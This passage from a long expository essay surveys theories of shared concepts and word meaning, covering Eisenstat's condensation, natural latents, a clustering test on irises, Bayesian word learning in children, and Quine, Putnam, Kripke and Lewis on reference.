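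Eisenstat also proved an approximate version, which he calls the objectivity theorem. It concerns one of Alice's concepts and a few groups of givens, each of which is nearly enough to reveal that concept. Each group has a corresponding collection, made up of all of Bob's latent variables that contribute to anything in the group. The theorem bounds how uncertain someone would be about Alice's concept if they knew only the variables that appear in every collection. The bound adds up how far each group falls short of revealing the concept and how much Bob's collections depend on one another beyond their common members.

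The theorem needs the flexibility that the choice of groups provides, because in an imperfect system some of the information that belongs to one concept may end up in a neighbouring one. Bob might have no single variable that matches Alice's concept, but a slightly larger group of his variables could determine it almost completely.

### How natural latents fit in

In March 2026, Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked out how natural latents and condensation are related. A natural latent becomes a condensation if it contributes to every observable and each observable also gets its own variable containing that observable's full contents. This repeats some information, but the conditioned score doesn't count it twice. If the natural latent is approximate, this adds at most about twice the latent's error to the condensation's score. The agreement theorem for natural latents is therefore a special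 case of the one for condensation, in which there is only one shared concept.

The other direction is harder. For any group of givens in an approximate condensation, all the latent variables that contribute to more than one member of the group together approximately mediate between the members. Anyone can approximately work them out from the group even if any one member is missing. For the three newspapers, these variables are the winner and the state of the bridge, and any two newspapers reveal both.

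That is only a weak natural latent, since the national newspaper by itself doesn't reveal the bridge. The all-but-one condition seemed too weak for recognising a dog from its atoms. For an ordinary natural latent, all members of the group must share nearly everything that any of them have in common. The two local newspapers meet this condition, and so might a litter of puppies, but a mixed group of animals would not.

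### Concepts that take several examples to reveal

Perfect condensation requires each given to reveal every concept that contributes to it, which is a strict condition. In the earlier example, correspondents each name the wrong winner one time in ten. If each report is a separate given, the sensible system has one variable for the true winner and another for each report. Answering a question about a single report then takes 1.47 bits when 1 bit would do, because one report doesn't settle who won. Answering a question about nine reports takes 5.2 bits, of which less than 0.005 bits are wasted. Storing the reports separately would be perfect for a single report but would take 9 bits for all nine.

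The bias of a coin, which is Demski's example of a latent variable that contributes to everything, has the same problem.

Some concepts do better. In one of Gillen and Chiang's examples, the givens are the positions of 36 points that form four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two groups. A good system has one variable for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre, and one for the shared shape. One point is enough to locate its cluster fairly well, so the score for most sets of questions is close to the minimum. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones gets a perfect score for questions about the first few points and a terrible one for the last few.

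Eisenstat's more recent idea, almost perfect condensation, is meant for cases where it takes several examples to reveal a concept. It requires that there not be too many latent variables, and that any large enough sample of the givens a latent variable contributes to nearly reveals that variable. The latent variables must also be nearly independent given the ones above them. Eisenstat's example uses a collection of dice with unknown biases. Each given includes the sum of rolls of two different dice, and each die contributes to many givens. A single sum reveals little about either die, but a large number of sums reveal the biases of all the dice.

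How closely Alice's and Bob's concepts then match depends on how distinct the concepts are. A system is well separated if the sets of givens that any two of its concepts contribute to differ by more givens than it takes to reveal a concept. If both systems are well separated, Eisenstat says, their concepts should pair off one to one. If only Alice's is, each of her concepts should match a cluster of Bob's. If neither is, he expects at most that a small number of Bob's concepts determine each of Alice's, and vice versa. He has described these results informally and is still looking for examples less artificial than the dice.

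It is not yet clear how all this relates to the scores. A low conditioned score for every set of questions implies the sampling and independence conditions, but not the limit on the number of concepts. The converse requires a stronger sampling condition, because the correspondents' reports satisfy the current one once the sample is large enough, yet a single report still scores poorly.

Structure at intermediate scales is the hardest case. Suppose the data are the colours of points in a picture of a tree. One latent variable describes the rough shape of the tree, and another one of its branches. If the branch is a twig, anyone can work out the tree's shape from the other points, so the two concepts are well separated. But if it is a large bough, the tree's shape is uncertain from any sample that omits it. To meet the conditions, the bough would have to be both something that the tree's shape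 depends on and something separate from it.

A random walk is a cleaner example. Somebody steps left or right at random every second, and the givens are their positions over time. Alice summarises the walk by recording the position halfway through, then a quarter and three quarters of the way through, and so on. Bob does the same at slightly different times. The independence condition holds exactly in both systems, yet Bob has no variable for Alice's halfway position, though he can estimate it well from a few of his own variables. If Alice had a word for the halfway position, she could explain it to Bob, but it would not express a concept he already had.

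This matters because many ordinary words seem to name things at intermediate scales. A bough or a neighbourhood has no obvious boundary that every sensible observer would have to agree on, and the theorems don't provide one.

### The rule for fetching notebooks

People don't seem to fetch information the way the clerks do. Demski finds it artificial that a clerk must take every notebook with a relevant tag, and the results depend on this rule. If an index could instead direct the clerk to a different notebook for each combination of questions, the manager could write one compressed notebook per combination, and no two answers would need to share a concept. With 20 questions there would be over a million notebooks, but the theory doesn't penalize storage.

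Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. If only storage mattered, it would be best to compress everything together, and if only retrieval mattered, it would be best to compress each answer separately. Shared concepts might emerge when both matter. That sounds more like human memory, which has limited room and needs to be quick, but nobody has yet proved that two minds making this trade-off would form matching concepts.

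The score also doesn't count computation time. A notebook can contain an answer in a form so condensed that working it out takes a billion years, and its score will be just as good. But many human concepts are useful mainly because they save thinking. The concept of a pinned piece is very useful to a chess player, but it adds no information for a clerk with unlimited time, so condensation gives no reason to include it.

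The theory also doesn't provide a method for finding a good system. With 50 givens, there are more than a thousand trillion sets of givens that a latent variable could contribute to, which is too many to try. Demski thinks the best way to judge the theory is to work through many more examples and see whether the latent variables are the ones people would find meaningful. Not much of that has happened yet. Harwood spoke to several people who had found Eisenstat's paper hard to read, and wrote a long post that covers only its definitions and scores, leaving the main theorems for a sequel.

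### Whose questions?

Alice and Bob must begin with the same givens, and their concepts depend on which givens those are. If Bob never reads the national newspaper, he has no reason to separate the match from the bridge. He and Alice each have a system that is perfect for their own questions. Similarly, a botanist and a cook can both organise what they know about tomatoes as well as possible and still group tomatoes with different things.

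Wentworth and Lorell make a similar assumption when they suppose that Alice and Bob agree on a way to divide up what they see. Eisenstat is more open about this assumption. According to Demski, he avoided the term "observable variables" because anyone who divides their observations into variables has already imposed a conceptual scheme on them. The givens may be concepts that somebody already has, and the new latent variables need not be definable in terms of them. This makes condensation a plausible account of how people build new concepts on old ones, such as "pedigree" on "dog" and "parent", but it doesn't explain where the first concepts came from.

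Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that one way of representing the world is correct. Eisenstat would rather say that agents can share concepts without any of those concepts being universally right. Yet Demski notes that Eisenstat's own theorem gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct, apart from differences in how people label or encode them.

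The two positions are closer than they look. The theorem picks out a correct set of concepts only for particular givens with particular probabilities, and both belong to the agents. A community whose members share questions and expectations can therefore have a correct set of concepts that another community doesn't share. That could be enough for a theory of word meaning, since speakers need to match one another, not every possible mind. But the theory would have to explain why speakers of the same language share so many questions. This is probably partly because they learned the questions along with the words, in which case the language and the shared concepts depend on each other.

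## How could a word become attached to a concept after a few examples?

A two-year-old who already has the same concept of dogs as her parents still has to learn that "dog" is the word for it. Children learn such links quickly. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a 1978 experiment in which Carey and Bartlett showed children a blue tray and an olive-green one, and asked them to bring the chromium tray, not the blue one. Many of the children worked out that "chromium" meant olive green after hearing it once or twice, and about half of them still remembered the word five weeks later.

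### What can come out of the box?

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* gives an example in which Carol tells Alice that the fox jumped. Carol's words set a variable in Alice's model of the world, and Wentworth and Lorell call whatever does this in Alice's brain a magic box. Alice then updates the rest of her model as if she had seen the fox jump, and becomes more confident that it is awake. The meaning of the sentence is only the setting of the variable. Alice's other conclusions come from combining it with what she already believed.

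Wentworth and Lorell ask what can come out of the box, without trying to explain how it works. Any function of a variable is also a variable, so if Alice's model includes the temperature outside, it also includes the square of the temperature and whether the temperature is a prime number of degrees. Very few of these variables can be serious candidates for the meaning of a word.

Their argument for this is a matter of counting. Imagine a child whose visual input is a string of a million bits, so that there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs. A concept that sorts inputs into dogs and non-dogs gives a yes or a no for each of them, so the number of possible concepts is

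$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}.$$

It takes $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits to pick out one of these. That number has about 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Telling the child whether an image shows a dog gives her at most one bit. Even if she got a million bits from every example, she would need about $2^{999{,}980}$ examples.

With a list of 1,000 candidates, 10 bits would be enough. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that children must have a fairly short list before they hear the word. The variables on it have to cover most everyday words, and it must be possible to match the variables in one person's model to those in another's. Natural latents are an obvious thing to try, because any given set of observables has few of them and because theorems establish when Alice's must match Bob's.

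### A test on 150 irises

In the simplest version of the proposal, words are labels for clusters, groups of things that resemble one another in several ways. Alice and Bob each sort what they see into clusters before anybody tells them any names. If their clusters match and don't overlap much, one named example from each cluster is enough to learn all the names.

The observables here are the features of a single thing, such as a flower's petal length and petal width. The cluster has to mediate between these features, and you must be able to identify it while ignoring any one of them. This second condition is the weaker, all-but-one form of redundancy.

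Lorell tried this on a dataset of about 150 irises, which records the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals. He ran a standard clustering algorithm twice from different starting points and treated one run as Alice and the other as Bob. The cluster label had an entropy of 1.57 bits in each run, about the same as a choice between three equally likely clusters. Ignoring any one measurement lost between 0.004 and 0.177 bits of information about the label, and ignoring petal width lost the most.

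These errors add up to 0.168 bits for Alice and 0.246 for Bob. The theorem also adds each run's uncertainty about the label given all four measurements, which is 0.099 bits for each run. Bob's label should therefore leave at most 0.366 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, and hers at most 0.444 about his. When Lorell measured the uncertainty directly, it was 0.222 bits in both directions, so each run's labels contained about 86% of the information in the other's. With this much uncertainty, if the runs agreed completely about one cluster and sometimes confused the other two, they would disagree about roughly six flowers.

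The test shows that the errors can be calculated for real data and that the bounds aren't too loose to be useful. But it is very weak evidence about people. Both runs used the same algorithm on the same four measurements of the same flowers, so they were likely to mostly agree. The algorithm also assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster. This makes the mediation error exactly zero in the model, but among real irises in the same cluster, those with longer petals may well have wider ones too. Finally, the theorem requires the two runs to make the same predictions about new flowers, and theirs differed slightly, so the bounds are not strictly guaranteed to hold.

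The test also involves no words. The flowers come from three species, but Lorell compared the clusters only with each other, not with botanists' names for the species. It would be more interesting to compare the clusters of two people who grew up among different flowers but can still talk about irises.

### Teacups and free fall

Wentworth and Lorell also sketch a more ambitious model, which begins with a simulated teacup made of many particles. Because the cup is rigid, they don't need to track each particle separately. They only need the cup's "geometry", meaning how its particles are arranged relative to one another, and its "trajectory", meaning the path it takes through space.

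The cup's geometry should be a natural latent over time. You can work it out from the cup's state at any one moment, so it is redundant. If people move the cup around enough, its geometry is also the only thing about it today that helps predict its state next month, so it mediates. The trajectory should be a natural latent over the particles, since you can work out the whole cup's path from the path of any one particle if you already know the cup's geometry.

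This provides a variable for the shape of one cup, but the word "teacup" applies to many cups. So the model adds a layer of clusters. Alice has seen many rigid objects, and some have shapes similar enough to form a cluster, which the noun "teacup" labels. Verbs label clusters of trajectories, such as free fall.

Wentworth and Lorell say that the sketch has large gaps and proves nothing. The biggest gap is that they don't specify which features of a shape to use for clustering. The irises came with four measurements, but a teacup has no ready-made list of features. Clustering by handles might group it with jugs, while clustering by size might group it with egg cups. This is the old problem of how to divide the world into observables, and it recurs at each new layer.

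Another problem is that the definition produces a single variable for the shapes of all the objects in a room. Condensation may do better because each of its latent variables can contribute to just some of the givens. The mediation argument also needs the cup to move. If the cup stays at the back of a cupboard for a year, its position persists as well as its shape, so the natural latent would include which shelf it is on. Finally, the sketch covers only rigid objects and their movements, and leaves out adjectives and most other kinds of words.

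### One Dalmatian or three?

In these models one example is enough because the clusters hardly overlap, whereas everyday categories often do. If somebody points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal, and a child who already had all three concepts would still have to choose between them.

Xu and Tenenbaum, who are psychologists, treat the choice as a problem in probability. The learner gives each candidate meaning $h$ a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before any examples. She then multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability of getting these particular examples if $h$ is right. Assume that the speaker picks $n$ examples at random from the things the word applies to. For any meaning that covers all of them, the likelihood is

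$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size of } h}\right)^n,$$

and for any other meaning it is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. It favours smaller categories, and does so more strongly with every example.

In an imaginary world of 1,000 animals, 100 are dogs and 10 of the dogs are Dalmatians. The table shows how likely each meaning of "fep" is after one Dalmatian has been called a "fep", and after three have. In the middle columns, all three meanings seemed equally likely at first. In the last two, "dog" seemed 20 times as likely as either of the others, perhaps because people usually name things at that level.

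| Meaning | Equal priors, one example | Equal priors, three examples | "Dog" favoured, one example | "Dog" favoured, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian (10) | 90% | 99.9% | 33% | 98% |
| Dog (100) | 9% | 0.1% | 66% | 2% |
| Animal (1,000) | 0.9% | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.0001% |

The second and third Dalmatians don't rule anything out, because all three meanings cover them. But if "fep" meant dog, there would be only one chance in 1,000 that three randomly chosen feps would all be Dalmatians. Psychologists call this a suspicious coincidence.

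The learner judges whether a poodle is a fep by adding up the probabilities of all the meanings that include poodles. If she favoured "dog" at first, the probability that a poodle is a fep is about 67% after one Dalmatian and 2% after three. If the three examples were instead a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mongrel, "Dalmatian" would be impossible and the odds would be 20,000 to 1 in favour of "dog" over "animal".

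Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people behave like this. In the first experiment, 22 adults helped a puppet called Mr Frog, who speaks another language, to find the other feps among 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. In the third, 36 three- and four-year-olds did a similar task with toys, using terriers instead of Dalmatians. The table shows how often they accepted objects that matched the examples at each level, averaged over the three kinds of object.

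| Learners and examples | Same narrow category (Dalmatians) | Same middle category (other dogs) | Same broad category (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three from a narrow category | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one example | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three from a narrow category | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Examples of three different kinds of dog had the opposite effect. Adults then accepted 91% of other dogs and children accepted 75%, but both groups still rejected nearly all other animals.

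The children who saw only one example heard its name three times, so both groups heard the word equally often. Only the children who saw three different toys narrowed the word's meaning. This is hard to explain by simple association between words and features, because every terrier Mr Frog calls a fep is also a dog, so "fep" occurs with dog features as often as with terrier features.

Xu and Tenenbaum built the full model's list of candidate meanings by asking the adults how similar the objects were and arranging the objects in a tree. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' choices. The correlation rose to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum made the meanings "dog", "truck" and "pepper" ten times as likely in advance, but they chose the factor of ten to fit the data, which were only a dozen averages. The extra weight didn't improve the fit for children, so adults may have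 learned from experience that people usually say "dog" rather than "Dalmatian".

### How well the findings have held up

The size principle makes sense only if the examples are something like a random sample. Xu and Tenenbaum therefore ran another experiment in which the experimenter named one object and then offered children a sticker if they could find two more feps. The children chose objects very like the first one. They ended up with almost the same three examples as children taught by the experimenter, but they took the word to have a broader meaning, as they should if they knew that the examples were similar because of their own choices. The psychologists Molly Lewis and Michael Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated this in five experiments and found the same effect overall, but it was smaller.

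The suspicious coincidence has been more controversial. In 2011, Spencer and three colleagues argued that it appears only when people see all the examples at once. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) found it in 511 people online whether the examples appeared together or one after another. Lewis and Frank's *Still Suspicious* (2018) reports 12 studies with the same conclusion about timing. The order of the trials did matter, though. The adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment always saw single examples first, so when three Dalmatians appeared, they may have looked for a reason for the extra two. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in children, and the children who saw one example were not the ones who saw three.

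*When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011) reports a more awkward result. It measured what children already knew about the categories and found that those who knew more were less sensitive to the coincidence, even though they would presumably find it easier to think of "Dalmatian" as a possible meaning. Repeatedly stressing the new word also made the effect disappear. People probably do make this kind of inference, but how strongly they make it seems to depend a lot on the task.

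Even if the size principle is right, a learner still needs a short list of candidate meanings. If she gave the same prior probability to every possible set of objects, she would conclude that "fep" applies to those three dogs and nothing else, because the smallest set that covers the examples is always the set of examples itself. Xu and Tenenbaum say that a learner can generalise only if most of her prior probability is on a small number of meanings. They took those meanings from adults' similarity ratings, and they don't explain where children get theirs.

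This makes their account a good complement to a theory of latent variables. The size principle explains how a child chooses between "Dalmatian" and "dog", and the theorems might explain why she has the same candidate concepts as her parents. Condensation looks like the better theory to combine with the size principle because its concepts can nest. But the combination wouldn't solve Quine's problem. Any example of a cordate is also an example of a renate, so a child couldn't learn which of the two a word means from any number of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum accept that they deal only with which things a word applies to, and that other aspects of its meaning may be harder to learn.

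Children also learn their very first words more slowly. Between 12 and 18 months, they often need to hear a word many times and sometimes lose it again. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest several reasons, such as poor memory or not yet grasping that words refer to things. These children may also not have the right candidate meanings yet. Wentworth and Lorell should expect this if children have to form clusters before they can attach words to them.

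### A short list or a strong prior?

One of Demski's objections, in the discussion under *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, is that the counting argument doesn't show that there are few possible meanings, since children could learn a word from a few examples if they and adults expected the same meanings. Suppose Alice has to find Bob somewhere in the galaxy, and Bob can send her only a very short message. Both of them come from Earth, so if he says "the moon", she knows which moon he means. With a longer message he could direct her anywhere. But somebody who watched them do this a few times might think that there were only a few places where Bob could hide.

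Demski accepts a weaker and better version of the argument, that few meanings have a substantial prior probability. A meaning with prior probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to convey, so a strange meaning takes more information to convey but can still be learned. Nobody learns what "offside" means in football from one example, but most people can learn it from a long enough explanation. If there were a strict list of possible meanings, "offside" would have to be on it already.

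The source of the prior then matters. Byrnes doubted that anyone could describe the likely meanings except as whatever the human brain's learning algorithm produces. For example, someone who was once attacked by a squirrel may see the risk of squirrel attacks everywhere, though hardly anyone else thinks about it. Wentworth called Byrnes's examples some of the most useful criticism he had received in four years of work on the subject. If Byrnes is right, children can still learn words from their parents because their brains are similar, but there is much less reason to expect an AI system to have the same candidate meanings.

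### What does "Ball!" mean?

When Alice hears that the fox jumped, she can update on that information. But Demski pointed out that if Carol just shouts "Ball!", she hasn't said anything true or false. She might mean that a ball is about to hit Alice, or that they have left the basketball at the court. So we still need to explain what a single word contributes, even if we know what Alice should update on when she hears a sentence.

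A word could supply part of a setting. For example, "teacup" could mean that some object's cluster label is "teacup", with the rest of the sentence identifying which object. Wentworth and Lorell hope that once they know what words can mean, building the meanings of sentences will usually be straightforward.

A learner can also update on the fact that Carol said the word, whatever she meant by it. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) built a model that does this. It treats the objects a speaker intends to refer to as a hidden variable, and infers the most likely set of pairings between words and objects from what people say and which objects are present. In this model, "Ball!" is evidence about what "ball" means even though it asserts nothing. The model covers only names for objects, but it shows that the objection does not defeat a probabilistic account of learning.

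Demski's objection about literal meaning is harder to answer. If Carol tells Alice "You left the door open", she probably wants Alice to close it, but the words don't literally mean that. The magic box is supposed to output only the literal meaning. Wentworth and Lorell set aside whatever speakers suggest beyond that because they think their models are too crude for this to be the main problem, and they don't expect it to cause fundamental trouble later.

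Demski replied that they were relying on the distinction they had set aside. It is easy to define everything a Bayesian listener would infer from hearing Carol speak, but we still need to explain why only some of these inferences count as the literal meaning. He suggested that the difference might have something to do with which inferences hold in every context, but neither side developed this into a theory.

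Research on children suggests that they use speakers' intentions to learn what words literally mean. In a 1994 experiment that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, an adult said "Let's glip the doll", did one thing to it and said "Oops!", then did another and said "There!" Children understood that the second action was glipping. *Predicting Pragmatic Cue Integration in Adults' and Children's Inferences* (Bohn, Tessler and colleagues, 2022) also starts from the fact that children can learn unfamiliar words by reasoning about what a speaker intends. If so, it is a mistake to explain literal meaning first and add speakers' intentions afterwards.

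Demski also asked why the box couldn't output another sentence. His reasoning was that Alice should be able to put into words anything she learns from Carol's words alone, so a paraphrase would lose nothing. Wentworth answered that after you point at a cow and say "cow", a toddler can point at a different cow and say "cow?" A paraphrase of "cow" doesn't explain how the toddler does that. This seems a good answer, and it is close to David Lewis's complaint about Markerese.

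### Did language make the concepts match?

In Byrnes's story about the teddy bear, the concept comes first and the word later. Demski thinks that much of the influence may instead go from language to concepts. A machine that only had to predict its own sensations might organise everything around its own point of view, with no variable for a table that two people can see from different sides. People may think in terms of shared objects largely because they need to talk to one another. They grow up among others whom they have to understand, and language itself may make their private models comparable.

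Wentworth said he hadn't thought of this, but that it still makes sense to study the concepts people can share before the ones they can't. He also said that even a solitary predictor in a realistic environment might not use many concepts that people can't share, which is possible but untested.

Xu and Tenenbaum also suggest that a new word may prompt a child to form a new concept when it fits none of the child's existing candidates. A child plausibly has a concept of teddy bears before learning the name, but it is much harder to believe that she has a concept of Tuesday before learning the word "Tuesday". Tuesdays don't look different from Wednesdays, and a child who expects a swimming lesson every Tuesday does so because the adults around her already have the word.

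## Does a shared concept fix what a word refers to, and when it is misused?

Suppose that Alice and Bob have matching concepts and use the same words for them. Their concepts could still match each other without matching anything outside their minds. The translation theorem compares the variables in two minds using only probabilities and entropies. If the two newspapers had reported a chess game instead of a football match, with the same odds, every number in the calculation would have been the same. Whether Alice's variable is about football, and whether it is a mistake to call a fox a dog, must therefore depend on something outside the calculation.

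### A rabbit runs past

W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by pointing at other animals, asking "Gavagai?" and noting when the speaker agrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that every answer that supports "rabbit" supports "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because a rabbit is never present without its parts. "Brief stage in the life of a rabbit" fits too. Quine thought that no fact makes one of these translations right and the others wrong.

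The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning of "gavagai", since an ear isn't a foot. But the linguist has to translate the question too, and the phrase for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor looked for better versions of this test. Other philosophers think a translator can always keep the strange interpretation by changing how another word is translated.

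A variable for rabbits and one for undetached rabbit parts always have the same value, like the variables for "cordate" and "renate", so the translation theorem treats them as one variable. The linguist and the speaker may well share that variable, but this doesn't settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their parts.

The theorem is more useful against another of Quine's arguments, which begins with two theories that make all the same predictions. Quine thought a translator could attribute either theory to the speaker. Noam Chomsky objected that every science goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation differs because it remains undetermined even after we have settled on a theory of nature.

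Wentworth and Lorell's theorem limits how different two such theories can be. Under its conditions, the speaker's variables determine every natural latent in the linguist's theory, so the linguist can reject any translation that implies otherwise.

Quine accepted that a practical linguist would choose "rabbit". The blog post *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his explanation that linguists follow an unstated maxim that a short word probably stands for a lasting object that moves as a whole against its background. Quine thought the linguist was imposing this maxim on the speaker. But the teacup model gives a reason for any mind that has to predict solid objects to have variables for them, in which case the maxim would reflect how speakers themselves think. That still wouldn't settle whether the word refers to a rabbit or to its undetached parts, which move when the rabbit does.

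### Three animals and their names

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, had a more general argument. It can be illustrated with a world that contains only a dog called Rex, a cat called Tibbles and a parrot called Polly. Rex chases Tibbles, and there is no other chasing. The table shows the ordinary interpretation of a small language about this world, and another interpretation that moves every reference along by one place.

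| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | Rex | Tibbles |
| "Tibbles" | Tibbles | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Rex |
| "is a dog" | true of Rex | true of Tibbles |
| "is a bird" | true of Polly | true of Rex |
| "chases" | relates Rex to Tibbles | relates Tibbles to Polly |

On the ordinary interpretation, "Rex is a dog" is true because "Rex" refers to Rex and "is a dog" is true of Rex. On the shuffled interpretation, it is true because "Rex" refers to Tibbles and "is a dog" is true of Tibbles. "Rex chases Tibbles" and "Some dog chases something" are also true on both interpretations, and "Polly is a dog" is false on both. Every sentence keeps its truth value because the same shuffle applies to both the names and the predicates.

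Three objects allow six such interpretations, and twenty objects allow more than two billion billion. So even a complete list of the true sentences in a language would not determine what any of its words refer to. Putnam showed that adding the sentences that would be true in other possible circumstances would not determine this either. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, describes such arguments as concluding that there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney.

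In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) found that the problem recurs for minds described by probabilities, the kind Wentworth and Lorell study. He takes an interpretation of a person to assign a probability and a desirability to every way the world could be. Suppose Alice hears barking behind a fence, keeps away from the gate and never finds out what made the noise. On the natural interpretation, she is 90% sure it was a dog and 10% sure it was a recording, and she is afraid of dogs. On a second interpretation, the two possibilities are swapped, so she is 90% sure it was a recording and is afraid of recordings. Both interpretations predict exactly the same behaviour given the same evidence.

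A natural latent is partly protected against this because it is redundant. Each observable determines its value, so nobody can swap its values without changing the observables. But the observables also need an interpretation. If the variable is on whenever Alice hears barking, it could stand for a dog, a sound or the state of her ears.

The obvious objection to the shuffled interpretation of "Rex" is that Tibbles has nothing to do with people's use of the name, while Rex comes when they call it. Putnam replied that requiring a link between a name's use and what it refers to is just more theory. If somebody adds "names refer to the things that cause their use" to the true sentences, a shuffled interpretation can make that sentence true as well, by giving "cause" and "refer" strange meanings.

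Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answered that this misunderstands the requirement. A correct interpretation has to fit the actual causes, which is different from making a sentence about causes true. Similarly, a key fits a lock because of its shape, whether or not anyone has described the shape accurately. Lewis's answer seems right. If it is, then even on a theory where meaning depends on shared concepts, nothing added to what Alice and Bob say or think could replace a real connection with Rex. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks the paradox disappears, without appeal to metaphysics, once we consider who is using a language and how, but that too means looking beyond the sentences.

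### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973) gave the best-known argument that a speaker's surroundings affect what their words refer to. *Meaning and Reference* describes a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers isn't H₂O. It has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, and nobody can tell the two liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to find out, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both use the word "water", and they have the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam concluded that Oscar's word nevertheless refers to H₂O, and his double's to XYZ.

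The translation theorem applies to the two Oscars, because they make the same predictions about how their liquids look, taste and quench thirst. Any variable they posit to explain these things is the same in both heads. If that variable determined what "water" refers to, the word would refer to the same stuff for both of them. According to Putnam it does not, so people can share a concept perfectly and still refer to different things.

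In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) argues that "water" did not cover both liquids in 1750. When people point at a glass and say "this is water", they mean the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around them call water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, they take it back. Putnam stresses that being the same liquid is a theoretical relation, which may take any amount of scientific research to establish. A traveller from Earth in 1750 would have called XYZ "water" and been wrong, though nobody could have known it at the time.

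Someone who doesn't share this intuition could say that in 1750 the word did not yet refer to one of the two liquids rather than the other. Putnam's other example is harder to reject because it describes a real speaker. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms. He knew that no elm is a beech, so he presumably had two variables, but the permutation argument applies to them because swapping them would have changed nothing else he believed about trees.

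When a speaker's concept fits more than one thing, other people settle which one the word refers to. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people who buy, sell and wear gold care whether it is really gold, but only some of them can test it. The rest rely on these experts, so the word has a definite reference for everyone. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and complained that philosophers had treated all words like hammers, which one person can use alone.

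Saul Kripke's account extends this cooperation into the past, through chains of speakers who pass on a name. Kripke imagined a speaker whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem about arithmetic, when in fact a man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. The speaker's description fits Schmidt, but "Gödel" still refers to Gödel, because the speaker got the name from people who got it from others, and so on back to those who named him as a baby. Each person in the chain has to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from, so somebody who calls a pet aardvark Napoleon starts a new chain.

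A chain alone isn't always enough to fix what a word refers to. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. He presumably meant to use the name as others did, yet it now refers to the island. Evidently, a community's later usage can override a word's origin.

Lewis thought descriptions could account for most of this. For somebody like Putnam, the description that goes with "beech" could include the fact that beeches are, in a certain way, the source of the speaker's own uses of the word. A probabilistic model can include a variable of this kind, such as "the species that the experts call beech". The speaker then has in mind a description that picks out different trees in different places.

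The New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sarah Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now," which is only a slight exaggeration. But shared variables can still be useful if externalism is true. In Lewis's example, Fred and Ted have each heard of a pretty town called Castlemaine, but the two towns are at opposite ends of the earth. Lewis said that their beliefs have the same content in a narrow psychological sense, which explains why they would both pack a camera. Latent variables could account for that narrow content, while causes and other people determine what the words refer to. Some philosophers apply similar reasoning to language models, which get their words from people.

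### Would chemical tests separate the liquids?

A defender of latent variables could reply that the Oscars share a concept only because their observables are so limited. Suppose a merchant mixes equal numbers of bottles from the two planets. Every bottle looks and tastes the same, so the only natural latent over look and taste is a constant. If we add two chemical tests that each give one result for H₂O and another for XYZ, the kind of liquid is an exact natural latent over the two tests, just as the winner of the match was over the two newspapers. Anyone who could do the tests would have a reason to distinguish the liquids.

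This explains well how chemists came to have the concept, but nobody could do the tests in 1750. If the relevant observables are those that Oscar and his double could measure, the two have the same concept and the problem remains.

If the observables include every possible test, they will separate substances that we call by the same word. A mass spectrometer can often distinguish rain from sea water, because sea water contains slightly more of the heavy form of hydrogen, yet both are water. The word "jade" covers two minerals with different chemical compositions, and people went on calling both jade after chemists discovered this in the nineteenth century. So a test that separates two substances doesn't show that they need different words. Something has to select the differences that matter, but the theory of natural latents takes the choice of observables as given.

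A better reply is to let the variable stand for something unknown. Lewis said that heat is whatever fills a certain role, which includes making things feel hot and melting butter. The motion of molecules happens to fill it. Likewise, Oscar's variable might stand for whatever in the lakes around here looks, tastes and behaves like this. This reply fits the theory naturally, because people posit latent variables before they know much about them. But anyone who gives it accepts Putnam's conclusion, because what fills the role depends on the planet.

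### Are some things easier to mean than others?

Causes don't fully determine what a word refers to either. When Rex causes someone to say "dog", so do Rex's front half, the surface of Rex's coat and the light it reflects. Lewis added a constraint on the things words refer to, rather than on the speakers. He called a property natural if the things that have it are really similar, rather than an arbitrary collection, and thought that natural properties are more eligible to be what words mean.

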